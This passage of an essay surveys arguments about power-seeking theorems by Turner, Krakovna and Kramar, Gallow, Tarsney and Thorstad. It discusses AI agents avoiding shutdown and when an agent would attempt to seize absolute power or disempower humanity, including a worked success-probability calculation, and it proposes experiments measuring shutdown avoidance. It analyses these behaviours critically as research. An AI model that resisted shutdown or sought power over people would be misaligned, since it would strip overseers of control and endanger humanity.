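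The proof also seems to need a condition missing from the listed assumptions. They rule out a path from the new state back to the training states, but not a path in the other direction. If the robot could have left its usual route in training and reached an unseen office, a rearrangement that gives this office a very high reward would make the usual route suboptimal, so the rearranged goal would no longer be training-compatible.

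Weighting all goals equally is harder to defend. The two CoinRun goals each apply a simple rule to both the training levels and new ones. But the training-compatible set also contains every goal that rewards the coin in training and assigns unrelated rewards to unseen states, and these make up nearly all of the set. The trained agent behaved as if it had learned one of the simple goals, but a goal drawn uniformly at random from the set would almost never be that simple.

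An agent can learn a simple rule that is wrong, as happened in CoinRun, so Krakovna and Kramar are right that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what an agent will do in a new situation. That depends on what the agent learned. A robot that accepted many orders to switch off in training may have learned to follow such orders anywhere, while one that only ever lost reward by being switched off may have learned to avoid it. Neither prediction depends on how many other rooms the new building has. Krakovna and Kramar present their assumptions as simplifications and call for work on how likely these are to hold.

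### What random goals favour

Philosophers have studied the same inference in the more general setting of decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asks what we can predict about agents whose desires are random. As Tarsney reports, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humans may not preserve them, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards keeping options is also not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that we need substantive assumptions about what agents want before we can show that they will seek power in any problematic sense.

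Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree and ends with one of several outcomes. Its utility function is random, under three weak assumptions: every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, no region of possible utility functions is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

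In the simplest of Tarsney's four senses of power, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays active can usually still do nothing, so it keeps the lottery it would get from shutdown and has others too.

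Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of these choices in a way that predicts what random agents prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

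| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that considers all but one outcome good will try to make the bad one less likely, while an agent that considers only one outcome good will try to make that one more likely. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from not knowing the agent's goals.

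An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better, whatever the agent's utility function. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off desirable options such as a quiet life.

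Whether an agent tries to seize absolute power depends heavily on its chance of success. If success leads to the best outcome, worth 1, and failure to the worst, worth 0, the agent makes the attempt when its chance of success is higher than the utility of its present prospects. If that utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, 90% of such agents would make the attempt with a 90% chance of success, and 5% would with a 5% chance. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they need a well-founded distribution over utility functions and realistic estimates of the downsides.

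### From keeping options to catastrophe

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind. His 2026 paper defines the thesis that he thinks arguments for catastrophe need, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity in an existential catastrophe. This is much stronger than the claim that power is useful. Money helps with most people's goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law.

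Thorstad argues that the result about shutdown could explain why we might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but gives us no reason to expect an agent to try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

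A defender can answer that resistance to shutdown is dangerous even if it comes late in the argument, because it makes every other flaw harder to correct. That seems right, but the harm still depends on how bad the other flaws are. Thorstad points out that an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. The theorems don't establish either condition.

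### Different meanings of "power"

Part of the disagreement is over what "power" means. Turner and colleagues measure it by the average value that an agent can obtain, and Tarsney by the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about. Thorstad is concerned with power over humanity. Gallow warns that some definitions make the thesis trivial, because power is useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice.

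Tarsney concedes that his simplest results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that if one position is better than another in every direction, a random agent will almost certainly accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the better one.

An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney finds this plausible in many cases, but he leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others. So he and Thorstad can agree that random goals favour having more options, and that this alone doesn't establish a threat to humanity.

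Thorstad and Tarsney disagree more substantively about what an agent would gain by taking control. Thorstad endorses Gallow's point that a world without independent humans could offer fewer possibilities. This point matters less for an agent with nearly absolute power in Tarsney's sense, because it could bring about almost any outcome, including one with people in it. Whether any agent could get that much power is an empirical question, and Tarsney treats absolute power as an idealisation.

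Tarsney and Thorstad also make different assumptions about how much we know about an agent's goals. Tarsney models an observer who knows nothing about them, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real agents will be close to random. Thorstad thinks we already know enough about training and value learning to reject the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Thorstad's starting point is better for predicting what a particular trained agent will do, because we usually know a good deal about how developers trained it. Tarsney's is more useful for deciding which tendencies to look for when we know little.

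### What tests on trained agents can show

Thorstad supports his view with a small test in which he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living human a tumour to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that a capable system would interpret a careless instruction in the most literal way. It is weak evidence about what a model would do when it can act, since a misaligned model would give the same answer if it predicted that people would disapprove of the plan.

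The experiments with game-playing agents test behaviour directly. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then deforested new environments. Both acquired goals that their designers didn't intend, but the second agent used up the trees that its future harvests depended on and so reduced its own options. One agent can't refute a claim about most goals, but the example shows that an agent can acquire an unintended goal without tending to preserve its options. Thorstad also notes that many examples of this kind involve very simple systems.

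Similarly, measuring how often a trained agent avoids shutdown does not test the theorems. They concern shares of reward functions, not how often one agent acts, so they are compatible with an agent that resists shutdown in 80% of trials or in none. The measurement can still be important because it is direct evidence of what that training process produces.

Testing whether the count predicts anything about learning would require varying the rewards. An experimenter could train the same algorithm from scratch on 60 random reward functions in a building with two places to stay besides the shutdown state, and on 60 more in a building with ten. If the algorithm reliably maximizes long-run average reward, about 67% of the agents in the small building and 91% in the large one should avoid shutdown. With these sample sizes, the gap is more than three standard errors, which is large enough to detect.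 If agents avoided shutdown at the same rate in both buildings, the algorithm would be failing to maximize some of the rewards.

Even a clear success would only show what the algorithm learns from random rewards. To forecast how deployed systems will behave, a researcher would have to use rewards that designers write, train the agents as developers do, and then test them in situations that training didn't cover. The share of agents that avoid shutdown could then be high or low, and adding more rooms to the building might hardly change it.
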